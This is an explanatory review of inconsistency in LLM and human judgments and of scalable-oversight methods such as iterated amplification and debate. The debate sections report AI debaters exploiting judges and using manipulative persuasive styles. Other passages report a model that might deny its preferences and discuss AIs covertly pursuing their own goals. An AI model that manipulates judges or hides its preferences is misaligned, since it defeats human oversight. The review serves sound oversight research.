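A model that treats the two questions as opposites scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91 when the question listed "yes" before "no", and about −0.49, calculated from Huang's figures, when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures its bias towards "no", and half the difference, 0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option comes last. Someone who neither approves nor opposes could reasonably say "no" to both questions, so part of the −0.70 may not be an error, but the order of the options should not affect the answer.

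A model can score near zero and still have another bias. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 with reasoning turned off. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order and meaning, the model favoured whichever option affirmed the question, by +0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Yes/no questions can't distinguish this from a bias toward the word "yes", because affirming always means saying "yes".

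These biases mattered most on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, so a model can look unbiased because the test cases are easy for it. Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning showed only small biases, but its answers were so decisive that Huang could not tell how susceptible it would be on harder cases.

Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Classifiers from two companies agreed 99.3 percent of the time, and the decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore came from requiring models to answer yes or no when their judgments were fairly stable. Developers who train on one-word verdicts risk teaching the next model the effects of the yes-or-no format along with the judgments.

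### Whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning

Developers first train a chat model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then fine-tune it to act as an assistant. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out which stage causes the biases. The chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the version with only pretraining did not. Maier says in Dolan's article that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had "induced the biases".

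Researchers fine-tuned the third version, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments to predict people's choices. It did not show the two strong biases either. This training does not reward a model for being more consistent than people, so sampling from its predictions should reproduce their inconsistency. Centaur's lack of a strong "no" bias fits this account, because people hardly have one. But it is weak evidence that Centaur accurately reproduces people's choices, since the pretrained model also lacked that bias, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would have shown people's milder omission bias.

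Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds to measure how much the results varied by chance. If the fine-tuning data causes the biases, models that share the data should have similar ones, but if pretraining does, each model should keep its biases when the data changes.

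Researchers measured 32 biases by comparing models' answers to a neutral question with their answers to one containing a trigger. To test anchoring, for example, they asked models what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether the share should be more than 74 percent. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where a negative score means the reverse of the human bias.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits (from −1 to 1), grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even the better grouping left a lot of variation unexplained. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the pretraining text. But Itzhak and colleagues found the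 same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model's pretraining can determine which biases it develops while fine-tuning brings them out. Three of the biases in Itzhak and colleagues' data illustrate this:

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
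| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgments of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgments of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of the scores were close to zero before fine-tuning and much larger afterwards. Two of OLMo's scores went in the opposite direction from the human bias, so these models did not simply inherit human errors. The models were fine-tuned on example answers, so the experiment did not test Maier's claim that training on people's comparisons is to blame.

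Fine-tuning may not be necessary for every bias. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models without fine-tuning can favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher actual payoffs.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest correcting biases during pretraining. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects that many biases come from rules of thumb that usually work, so developers would have to decide which ones to keep.

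### Test problems that models have already read

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of these experiments. Nineteen of Huang's 20 dilemmas use the original wording of earlier studies, and Huang accepts that the training data may have included them. It could also have included the Reddit posts that Cheung and colleagues adapted.

This exposure could make a model look more or less biased than it is. A model trained on text about the disease problem might recognise it and give the same answer to both versions, but still answer inconsistently when a less familiar problem is framed in different ways. Or it might repeat the majority answers that textbooks report, which would look like a human bias even if the model didn't show that bias on other problems.

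A model is less likely to have memorised answers to tests that use new scenarios, though it could still recognise the type of test. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 such tests covering 30 biases, and Itzhak and colleagues used these for most of their measurements. In one scenario, the model is a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company. Comparing one model's answers to the same dilemma in different formats also helps control for memorisation, because the model is equally familiar with the dilemma each time.

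### Utility Engineering and its critics

Other tests suggest that models can be very consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these to the choices:

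P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ converts the gap between two utilities into a probability using the normal distribution. Like the Bradley-Terry formula, it represents all of a model's preferences with one ranking, so it fits badly if those preferences contain many cycles.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. This doesn't show that the models are more consistent than people, because researchers chose the gambles in human experiments for being hard to tell apart, whereas many pairs from a varied list are easy to rank. Combining the answers from both orders of the options also hides some inconsistency, since a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent between the two.

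Consistent preferences can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny such a preference if asked directly.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

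| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5 percent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. They did not apply this ranking consistently when comparing the outcome with something else. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than Mini, which counts against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale.

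A model fails this test if its win rate dips even slightly across the seven versions, but a model that never chooses any of them passes, because its win rate never falls. Opus 4.6's high score may partly reflect this, since its average win rate hardly changed between versions. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining passed 10.1 percent of the time, even though its preferences rose significantly with quality in 87.4 percent of comparisons. The pass rates are therefore a poor measure of how incoherent a model is overall, though they reveal contradictions that a fitted ranking can miss.

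Later work suggests that the answer depends on what researchers ask. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A single ranking predicted 94.4 percent of the choices it had not been fitted to, but the paper also describes a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for a chair and $30 for a lamp, it should also estimate that they would need $20 to accept the lamp instead of the chair. The models' answers were too inconsistent for one utility function to summarise them. The student whose prices for bets contradicted his choices was inconsistent in a similar way.

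### How reliable AI judges are

Inconsistency matters most in models that grade other models, because developers use their verdicts in place of people's. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that task. People departed from their usual answer at a similar rate, 12 to 14 percent, in the contested kidney choices, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

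Rates on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, and about three tasks in ten produced the same verdict every time. On the worst task, the most common verdict came up in only 44 percent of trials, a share below half because judges could also declare a tie. Yagubyan had chosen pairs of similar quality, so judges would probably change their verdicts less often when one answer is clearly better.

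Some of the changes were not random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, and GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever came first on 21 of the 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. Repeating a comparison in a fixed order would make the verdict more stable without removing this bias.

Unstable verdicts can also create cycles. Suppose a judge has a fixed ranking of three answers but contradicts it in a fraction f of its verdicts. If it compares each pair once, the three verdicts form a cycle with probability f(1 − f), which is about 12 percent when f is 13.6 percent. As with people's slips, repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict would remove most of these cycles.

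Rewording the instructions causes larger changes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, with randomness almost turned off. Repeated runs with the same instructions agreed at a kappa of 0.89. Across five equivalent wordings, average agreement fell to 0.40, though another passage of the paper gives 0.24. Either drop is far larger than the one among human raters described earlier. Agreement was higher when the models checked whether an answer followed from the evidence (0.69) than when they judged the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

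Developers can make a judge more repeatable by turning off its randomness, but this doesn't make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three open models. The steadiest, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of comparisons between chatbot conversations. In a simpler task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. The table gives their accuracy against human labels, where guessing would score 50 percent:

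| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off randomness slightly reduced accuracy for all three judges. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, but it can't correct a mistake that a judge makes in most runs, and the best judge was still wrong about a fifth of the time.

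## Iterated amplification and debate with fallible judges

Repeating a question can't correct a judge's usual mistakes, so iterated amplification and debate break a hard question into easier ones, in the hope that people will judge these correctly even if they would get the hard one wrong. But in a long chain of easy judgments, there are many points where someone could make a mistake, and different people may make the same mistakes even on easy questions.

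### How iterated amplification works

Iterated amplification, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts with a person and a model that imitates that person on short tasks. Suppose the question is whether a city should build a tram line. The person splits it into smaller questions, such as how many people would ride the trams and what else the money could buy, and gives each one to a separate copy of the model. The person then combines the copies' answers into a recommendation. Developers repeat this for many questions and then train a new model to give the recommendations directly, a step called distillation. The new model replaces the old one as the person's assistant, and the process starts again with harder questions.

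The argument that the scheme is safe proceeds round by round. If the assistants are trustworthy and the person combines their work sensibly, the result should be trustworthy, and so should a model that has learned to reproduce it. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He doesn't see this limit as a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. The objection becomes strong if some errors survive any amount of thought. The philosophers who had to stop and reflect on their dilemmas were swayed as much as the others, but they had only seconds to think, not years.

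Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Thousands of well-meaning people could each spend a day on a fragment of an engineering problem that none of them understands. Their good intentions wouldn't influence the design, because none of them could tell what it was for. Christiano agrees that this could happen. He thinks the real disagreement is over whether hard thinking can be divided into parts without losing that understanding, and he wants experiments to settle it.

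They also disagree about how exact the imitation has to be. Yudkowsky finds the idea attractive because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, which isn't true of an AI that maximises the person's approval. But he thinks perfect imitation would require an AI more capable than the person, and he doesn't know how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse. Christiano plans for imperfect copies, which he expects to "mess up all over the place". He wants to design the system so that their mistakes make it less competent but not dangerous.

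### How errors multiply

Even harmless mistakes are a problem if there are enough of them. As in the long tasks described earlier, one wrong step can spoil the whole answer, and with an error rate of 1 percent, 100 steps are all right only 37 percent of the time. Iterated amplification can reach 100 steps in two rounds. If the person combines ten answers in the first round, the result is wrong about 10 percent of the time. A model that copies those results perfectly has the same error rate, so combining ten of its answers in the second round gives a wrong result 63 percent of the time, and after a third round the result is almost never right.

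Engineers deal with unreliable parts by using several of them and taking a majority vote. With three independent tries at each step, the majority is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong. If each try is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. Voting therefore reduces an error rate of 1 percent to 0.03 percent, and raises the chance of getting all 100 steps right to 97 percent.

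This works only if the tries fail independently. If the errors come from particular questions that mislead the person every time, all three tries fail together and the vote changes nothing:

| Where the 1 percent error rate comes from | Error rate after a majority of three | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 0.03% | 97% |
| Half random slips, half questions that mislead every try | 0.51% | 60% |
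| Questions that mislead every try | 1% | 37% |
| Random slips, with a vote-counter who also errs 1 percent of the time | 1.03% | 36% |

The last row of the table concerns whoever combines the answers. The mathematician John von Neumann studied how errors at this step affect computers built from unreliable parts. If the part that takes the majority of three answers errs at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than the answers it receives, as long as those are right more than half the time. Software can count yes-or-no votes almost perfectly. But if the answers are paragraphs of advice, someone has to decide which ones agree, and they can get that wrong too.

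### Reliability amplification and its critics

Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a version of voting for such open-ended answers. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each of the three copies has a 1 percent chance of being bad, meaning it tries to mislead the others. Exactly one copy is bad 2.9 percent of the time, and two or more are bad 0.03 percent of the time. If the good copies can't recognise a bad proposal and the system picks at random, it picks the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate stays at about 1 percent. If they reject the bad proposal nine times out of ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3 percent, and the chance of making 100 good decisions in a row rises from 37 to 72 percent.

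Christiano pointed out several weaknesses himself. If the good copies can't agree on which of 99 good answers to give, the vote may not single out the one bad answer. Over a sequence of decisions, the copies also have to agree on a plan, because otherwise choosing one copy's first move commits the group to the rest of that copy's plan. Discussion leaves less time for thinking about the problem. If the bad agent is much more intelligent than the good ones, it will probably dominate the discussion.

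The objection that matters most for human inconsistency is that the scheme assumes the agent is unlikely to fail on any given question. A critic pointed out that voting makes failure even more likely on questions where the agent is very likely to fail. Another doubted that three identical agents could usefully check each other.

Christiano replied that the scheme addresses only failures that don't depend on the question. He treats questions that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, security amplification. *Universality and Security Amplification* describes the aim as combining many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack is a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. The hope is to break a large question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. This might help if complicated arguments are what mislead people, but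 the disease problem takes only a few sentences to describe and still misleads most people.

So reliability amplification deals with something close to occasion noise, and leaves shared error to a second method.

### How debate works

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems trained to win defend different answers to a question, and a judge decides which one wins. If one debater supports its answer with ten claims, the other attacks the weakest, and the debate continues on that claim alone until it reaches something the judge can check. The judge examines only one branch of the argument, whereas an amplified person would need all ten claims checked. The method depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend.

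A debater can also hide a false step in a long argument so well that even a capable opponent can't find it efficiently. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around it for some questions. In the paper's example, an AI called Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published research supports it, and another AI called Bob looks for flaws.

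Suppose there are 99 relevant papers and Alice says that two-thirds of them support her. If her overall claim is false, no more than half do, so she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she cites. Bob can check one cited paper at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of catching her. But if Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false description could be enough to make her overall claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

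Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Alice has to use arguments that would survive a few mistakes, and she can still win whenever her claim is true and such an argument exists. If each paper leads to a further argument of the same kind, Bob's chance of catching a lie falls by a factor of four at each level. With four levels, his chance is 1 in 256, so about 1,200 repetitions give a 99 percent chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking every branch would take about 96 million judgments.

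They also prove that no other method can need substantially fewer steps if it can only ask people questions and receive their answers. A more efficient protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

Avoiding sensitive arguments should also help with human error because, as Li and colleagues point out, every step relies on fuzzy judgment. A claim that two-thirds of the papers support would survive a few misjudged papers. But the proof doesn't cover judges who are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. If people share a mistake about how to read such papers, even a perfect debate will reach the conclusion that follows from the mistake. The same paper lets the human checker err, but its guarantees require users to supply limits on how often a check passes a false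 claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

### Irving's model of a judge with unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute tries to build human error into the theory. He represents the human as a random function H. Given a question x, it returns an answer drawn from some set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A procedure can overcome this randomness by asking often enough. To deal with systematic errors, he adds an assumption:

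H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from a distribution μ

Nobody needs to know which questions these are. Irving then changes the rules so that Alice can win only if her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions as rejected. Whenever the debate asks the human one of these, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes. His only limit is:

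probability that R rejects x, for x drawn from μ ≤ ε

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. In the example with 99 papers, suppose μ covers only the 99 questions about whether each paper supports the claim, and ε is 5 percent, so Bob can overturn four answers. Alice wins if 66 papers support her, because she still has 62, but she loses if only 50 do, because Bob can overturn four of those too, leaving her with 46.

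The hard part is choosing μ. Irving considers using the questions that people normally receive. If there are a million of these, all equally likely, an ε of 5 percent lets Bob overturn 50,000 answers. By overturning 99 answers about Alice's papers, he can win however strong her evidence is. Allowing him fewer would protect Alice better but guard less against human error.

Developers could instead record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge and measure ε on those. But a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low one in debate, because debaters who want to win may steer towards questions that people get wrong. If people err on 1 percent of ordinary questions, but a third of debates end on one of those, the judge gets the final question wrong in a third of debates.

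Bob also needs a way to commit to his rule in advance, since the rule may cover more questions than he could list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the original question. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether to reject a particular question, and the developers can test him on random questions to see whether he rejects too many. Cliff has to work out his strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

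### Whether anyone can measure ε

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, asked in a comment how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions developers would want to ask have no known right answers to compare with people's. Wei Dai also doubted that many useful claims would survive Bob's rule. For example, the answers relevant to whether one particular program ever stops are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can overturn all of them. The example with a million questions works the same way.

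Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with more time. Comparing these with ordinary answers would give some information about ε if μ is known, which he said is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". He did not address the example of the computer programs.

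The comparison with experts finds only the errors that expertise and time remove. It would miss errors that experts share with everyone else, such as the effect of question order on moral philosophers. Raising ε as far as possible avoids measurement, but it determines only how much error the system can tolerate. Safety depends on how much error there is, and nothing in the procedure will reveal whether people are wrong more often than the system can tolerate. Wei Dai's objection therefore stands for questions where nobody has reliable answers, though Irving's model makes explicit what would have to be true for debate to work.

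Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single fraction was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing tasks beyond their ability, and many of those mistakes are close to random, while mistakes caused by manipulation all favor what the manipulator wants. Dearnaley wants AI systems to study and correct for these patterns, but this requires an AI that is already aligned enough to do the work honestly.

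### Correlated evidence in automated alignment research

In Irving's model, people give simple answers, which are combined by fixed rules. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, also at the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important judgments don't fit this form. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe. This research must produce a single estimate of how likely the new AI is to be covertly pursuing its own goals.

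Suppose ten papers each double the odds that an AI is safe, and researchers start from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, so the risk is about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and are worthless if it is. The risk is then about 5 percent, fifty times higher, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Even if every paper's conclusion follows from the theory, an estimate that treats the papers as independent could be badly wrong. Correlated errors limit averaging in the same way.

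Using AIs as researchers may make this worse because copies of one model share training data and blind spots. They can also produce far more papers than people can, which makes the connections between papers harder to trace. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 obvious mistakes and 20 of 100 subtle ones, 80 of the 90 that remain are subtle.

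In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here they might do so only after the AI was already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that amplification or debate can solve this yet. Both would split the safety estimate into smaller questions, but experts would still disagree about some of these, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Recombining the parts is harder, because debate usually treats a claim as following logically from its parts, whereas here the parts are probabilities that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows.

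One proposal is to test new protocols on problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Another is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. This would leave fewer correlations to untangle, but people would have to trust the agents' choice of what to keep.

### Trials that compared debate with a single adviser

The theory leaves open whether real people judge better after hearing both sides. Researchers usually test this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer.

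In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged each claim before and after questioning either one adviser or two opposing ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

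Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The advantage of debate was largest for judges with mainstream views, who were right 71.1 percent of the time after a debate and 55.9 percent after hearing one adviser. When a single adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the correct one, only 49.3 percent of them kept their answer.

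Sceptical judges also did better with debate, by 69.0 to 64.3 percent, but the difference may be due to chance. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2, while a figure caption gives one below 0.01. This discrepancy matters more than most because people with strong prior beliefs are an important test for debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and roughly half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge read only one debate, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

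This gain is partly due to the low starting point. Judges had only two answers to choose from, so a debate that confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41 to about 50 percent. The percentages suggest that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate. Guessers would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The result is good evidence that debate dislodges false beliefs but weaker evidence that it leads people to true ones. Judges also did better on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, but that improvement was not significant.

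Several judges did better than one, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, a correct minority abandoned its answer more often than an incorrect minority corrected its own, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the incorrect minority was more likely to change its answer.

### Trials with an adviser that is usually right

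*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser who must defend an assigned answer can be an artificially weak baseline. An AI in normal use gives the answer it thinks best, and is right more than half the time. A person who trusts that answer may do quite well, so an oversight method has to produce better results than trusting the AI would.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple methods under this condition. In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI that answered three of the four correctly. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

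The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73 percent of the time, and people who didn't were right 69 percent of the time. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right 75 percent of the time. But in the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones oversight is for, people who had seen both sides were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so another study should try to confirm it.

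Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had answered wrongly in the researchers' earlier tests. In 20 of those, the AI supported the right answer when participants asked it, perhaps because they worded the question differently or its answers vary at random. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would probably not work against an AI that lied competently or whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

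Their other study gave people much more time. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw the AI's answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and half also received AI-written suggestions for what to check. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with them and 74 percent without. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

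Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI on the rest. That strategy improves scores without detecting any of the AI's mistakes, and it stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows.

| Trial | How often the single adviser was right | Accuracy with the single adviser | Accuracy after both sides' arguments |
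|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | About 50% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75% | 69% | 73% |

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study read one argument for each side and could then question the AI, so they did not see a full debate. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues (2026) say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about how promising oversight is in general. Still, the three trials fit a pattern in which hearing both sides protects people from an adviser who is often wrong, but has not yet led to better judgments than simply trusting an adviser who is usually right.

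Debate also seems to work better when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues report that, in earlier work, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

### Persuasive styles in debate

In the trials above, both sides argued in much the same way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side a manipulative style. Two AI systems argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one of 68 debates based on four stories. In most debates, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or verbosity, sometimes to accuse the real culprit and sometimes to accuse an innocent suspect.

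Together, these styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four had a significant effect on its own, though all the estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues had first tested the manipulated debates on six AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The result therefore shows that these styles can sway verdicts, but it probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt.

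How much this would harm training is also uncertain. Only one side used the style in each debate, but in training both debaters could learn it. If it helped true and false answers equally, its effects would tend to cancel out, although verdicts would depend less on the evidence. A style that helped false answers more would be more dangerous, but the combined result doesn't show whether any of these styles did.

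Only 30 percent of judges noticed which side was biased. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. This might mean that directing judges to such evidence could improve verdicts, or only that more careful readers tend to mention it.

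Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and that side spoke first in two of the four, so those two mysteries may just have been easier.

The debaters in all these trials followed instructions, and none had been trained with rewards for winning over human judges. Such training would create the strongest incentive to find people's weaknesses. The closest evidence comes from training with AI judges, where Carro and colleagues cite mixed results. In one study, models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. In another, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

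## Trials of ways to combine and correct judgments

Amplification and debate change the questions that people have to judge. A simpler approach keeps the questions and improves the judgments, either by combining several judgments or by getting people to correct their own. Most trials of these methods used questions with known answers, so researchers could measure how much error each method removed.

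### Averaging across people

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from the calories in a food to the species of a tree. For the crowd's answer, they used the median on numerical questions and the most popular choice on multiple-choice ones. On average, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65 percent of individual answers to the same question. Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd beat about 85 percent of people, because it rarely did badly, while even the best individuals sometimes did.

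The kind of average also matters. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions run by a Dutch casino chain, which offered €100,000 for the best guess at the number of objects in a large container. Some people guessed far too high, and the ordinary mean was at least 346 percent above the true number every year. The geometric mean, which multiplies n guesses together and takes the nth root, gives huge guesses less influence. For guesses of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000, the ordinary mean is 35,000 and the geometric mean is 20,000.

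The geometric mean was 19 percent too low in 2013, 32 percent too low in 2014 and 86 percent too high in 2015. With hundreds of thousands of guesses each year, random error can explain hardly any of this. In 2015 the geometric mean was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

### Asking the same person again

When only one person can answer, averaging that person's own guesses removes some noise. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight factual questions, then asked them again without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. They estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later about a third as much.

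The casino data show why a second person helps more. Van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into three parts:

error = shared error + personal bias + occasion noise

Call the shared error b, the variance of personal bias τ² and the variance of occasion noise σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person leaves a mean squared error of b² + τ², while averaging one guess each from n people leaves b² + (τ² + σ²)/n. The two are equal when:

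n = 1 + σ²/τ²

In the casino data, personal bias varied about twice as much as occasion noise. Averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person was therefore only as useful as averaging one guess each from about 1.5 people (n ≈ 1.5), so asking two people once each was better. Neither kind of averaging reduces b, the bias that everyone shares.

Averaging two guesses from the same person reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent when the person made both at once, and by about 30 percent when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. An earlier laboratory replication had found no benefit from delay.

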